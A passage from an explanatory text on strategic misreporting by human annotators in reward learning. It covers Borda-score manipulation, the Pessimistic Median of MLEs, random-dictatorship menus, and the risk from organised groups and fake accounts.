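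Choosing a different rule wouldn't help much. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if people may rank three or more options in any order and each option can win, the only strategy-proof way to choose one without chance is to let a fixed person decide. Three drafts that aren't in a straight line meet this condition, because users at different points on the map can rank them in all six possible orders. When the drafts are on a line, preferences are single-peaked, which rules out some orders, and choosing the median of the users' favourite drafts is strategy-proof.

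### Strategic annotators

Annotators usually choose between responses and don't report a position directly, but they can lie through their choices. Ordinary reward training is vulnerable because it ranks responses by Borda score. In the earlier example with responses at 0, 1 and 2, it ranked the response at 1 (0.63) above the one at 0 (0.57), although three of the five users were at 0. If two of the users at 0 falsely mark the response at 2 as better than the one at 1, the latter's score falls to 0.50 and their favourite wins. (Here the lie happens to produce the majority winner, but nothing guarantees that.)

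Fitting a separate reward for each annotator gives annotators other ways to gain by misreporting. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators whose rewards are weighted sums of features. In one of its examples, restated here with named features, response $a$ has half a unit each of detail and warmth, and response $b$ has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. One annotator values only detail and the other only warmth, both with a weight of 1.

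The total reward is 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, so a developer who maximises the total chooses $a$. Suppose the first annotator instead answers as if they disliked warmth, with a weight of −1. The estimated total for $a$ drops to 0.5, the developer chooses $b$, and the first annotator's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

One annotator can do much more damage than this. Suppose ten annotators each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about humour. An accurate response has almost 1 unit of accuracy. A useless one has 0.01 units of humour and almost 1 unit of rhyme, which nobody values. The eleventh annotator can make the useless response win by pretending to give rhyme a weight of 1. The true total reward then falls from about 1 to 0.01, and the eleventh annotator gains only 0.01.

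Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to show that one strategic annotator can make a published method called Pessimistic Social Welfare almost arbitrarily bad. The construction is a worst case because the ten honest annotators' weights add up to no more than the strategic annotator's weight, so that annotator can outweigh all of them. If each honest annotator also had a weight of 1, they would outweigh the strategic annotator by about ten to one, and the same lie would fail.

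They also prove that with $k$ annotators, the worst-case total reward of any strategy-proof method is at most $1/k$ of the best possible. They give every response its own feature, so that annotators can rank the responses in any order, and then apply Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to show that one annotator's favourite must win, even if the others consider it worthless and everyone finds another response almost perfect. The guarantee of 1.55 for the coordinatewise median doesn't contradict this, because it assumes distance-based losses and a model that can produce any point on the map.

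### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

To avoid this impossibility, Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the developer can set each feature independently to any level within its range, so the achievable combinations form a box. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), has five steps.

1. For each annotator, find the feature weights that make their recorded choices most probable.
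2. Draw a region around each estimate that is likely to contain the weights behind the annotator's answers. More comparisons make it smaller.
3. Take one set of weights from each annotator's region and compute the median weight for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination.
4. Score each policy, meaning each way the model could respond, by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
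5. Choose the policy with the highest score.

With unlimited data, the regions shrink to points and the method is exactly strategy-proof. Because the achievable features form a box, the best policy sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median weight is negative. This is in effect a majority vote on whether to have more or less of each feature. Suppose three annotators weight detail at 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1. The median is positive, so the model gives as much detail as possible. If the third annotator reported −10 instead, the mean would become negative but the median would still be 0.2.

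With limited data, estimation errors can change the sign of a median, which creates some incentive to lie. The method is then only approximately strategy-proof. With probability at least $1-\delta$, annotator $i$ can gain at most

$$C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $C$ is a constant, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per annotator. The number $\kappa_i$ is larger when those comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the model could adopt. All policies matter here, including poor ones, because a false report might lead to any of them. Four times as many comparisons halve the limit.

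This requirement is hard to meet with real data. In the benchmark of personalised reward models described earlier, the higher of the two median numbers of comparisons is 22. With 16 features, that makes $\sqrt{d/n}$ 0.85 before including the other factors. The box assumption is also doubtful for text, since more detail usually means more length.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the chosen policy approaches the best average reward as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. This requires the median weights to approach the mean weights, which doesn't happen in a lopsided population. If 60% of annotators give brevity a weight of 0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, however many annotators there are. The method would make responses as brief as possible, while the average reward favours making them longer. Even where the argument holds, the error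 bound contains a term proportional to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of annotators and $n$ is the number of comparisons from each. If the number of annotators doubles, each must provide four times as many comparisons to keep that term the same.

### Menus and random dictators

Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, also assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, but they let the developer randomise. They summarise a model by its impact, a list of numbers for how much its choices raise or lower each feature on average, compared with choosing between responses at random. A user's benefit is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the user's weight for that feature.

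The menus from the one-dimensional case reappear here. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a method is strategy-proof if and only if it gives each user their favourite impact from a menu that depends only on other users' reports. Salvador Barberà and Bezalel Peleg introduced such option-set mechanisms in 1990. Wojtowicz and colleagues' result is useful for testing a proposed method, but it doesn't show developers how to construct menus that lead to the same impact for everyone.

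One practical family of methods holds a separate vote on each question the model will face. Each vote counts only which response a user prefers, not how strongly, so exaggerating has no effect. The leading example is random dictatorship, in which the developer draws one user at random and gives the model that user's ideal behaviour. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a user's report matters only if the developer draws that user, who then gets what they asked for.

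Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can give every user the same expected benefit as the draw, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't have to run a different model for each possible dictator. This works because language models already choose their responses partly at random.

In the worst case, random dictatorship achieves almost none of the best possible total benefit. Suppose 90% of users slightly prefer one answer and 10% strongly prefer the other. Random dictatorship gives the majority's answer 90% of the time, even if the minority loses far more than the majority gains. Wojtowicz and colleagues found no such extreme loss in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. However, among 2,387 annotators of language-model responses, random dictatorship left some worse off than if the model had chosen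 a response at random, as did ordinary training and maximising total benefit.

Random dictatorship is less attractive on a map with ideal points. If the developer draws A, B or C with equal probability and uses that user's ideal point, the expected squared distances are 12, 12 and 13.3. As with the lottery over the three drafts, all three users would prefer a response at their mean, where the squared distances are about half as large. When rewards are weighted sums of features, an even lottery between two responses gives each user the same expected reward as a response halfway between them, so random dictatorship doesn't have this disadvantage.

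Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that ordinary pooled training can be strategy-proof, despite the Borda example, but only under three conditions. Annotators must choose without error, the training questions must match those the model will face, and the trained model must keep the probabilities it has learned, so that it behaves on average like a randomly drawn annotator. Developers usually push the model towards the highest-scoring response instead. A small lie can then change which response wins, so the guarantee no longer holds.

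### How likely is strategic misreporting?

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider misreporting a minor problem for today's chatbots and expect it to grow as AI systems make more consequential decisions. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* lists strategic annotation among the risks of learning from human feedback, but gives no data on how often it happens.

Paid annotators usually have little to gain from lying, because they may never use the model and can't see how their answers affect it. Tiredness and carelessness are more obvious reasons for their labels to be wrong, and a strategy-proof rule doesn't correct the errors they cause.

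When the developer infers users' positions on the map from their everyday choices, users would have to keep choosing responses they don't like to misrepresent their preferences. Most also don't know where they are on the map or how the developer combines positions. Their choices can still mislead the developer unintentionally. *Aggregation* gives the example of a smart pantry that concludes someone loves crisps when they would rather eat better but give in when crisps are available.

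The mean isn't strategy-proof, but each user can gain less by misreporting when there are many users. If everyone's position must lie between two prototypes, one user among 10,000 can move the mean by at most a ten-thousandth of the distance between the prototypes, which is too little to make lying worth the effort.

Organised groups are a more serious concern, particularly on questions of content moderation or politics. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect activists, companies and politicians to try to influence such systems. These groups could also create fake accounts. Strategy-proofness doesn't prevent this, because it only concerns what existing users report. Suppose 51 users are at 0 and 49 are at 1. Three fake accounts at 1 would move the median from 0 to 1, but the mean only from 0.49 to 0.50. When users are divided, checking that accounts belong to real people may therefore protect the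 result better than a strategy-proof rule.
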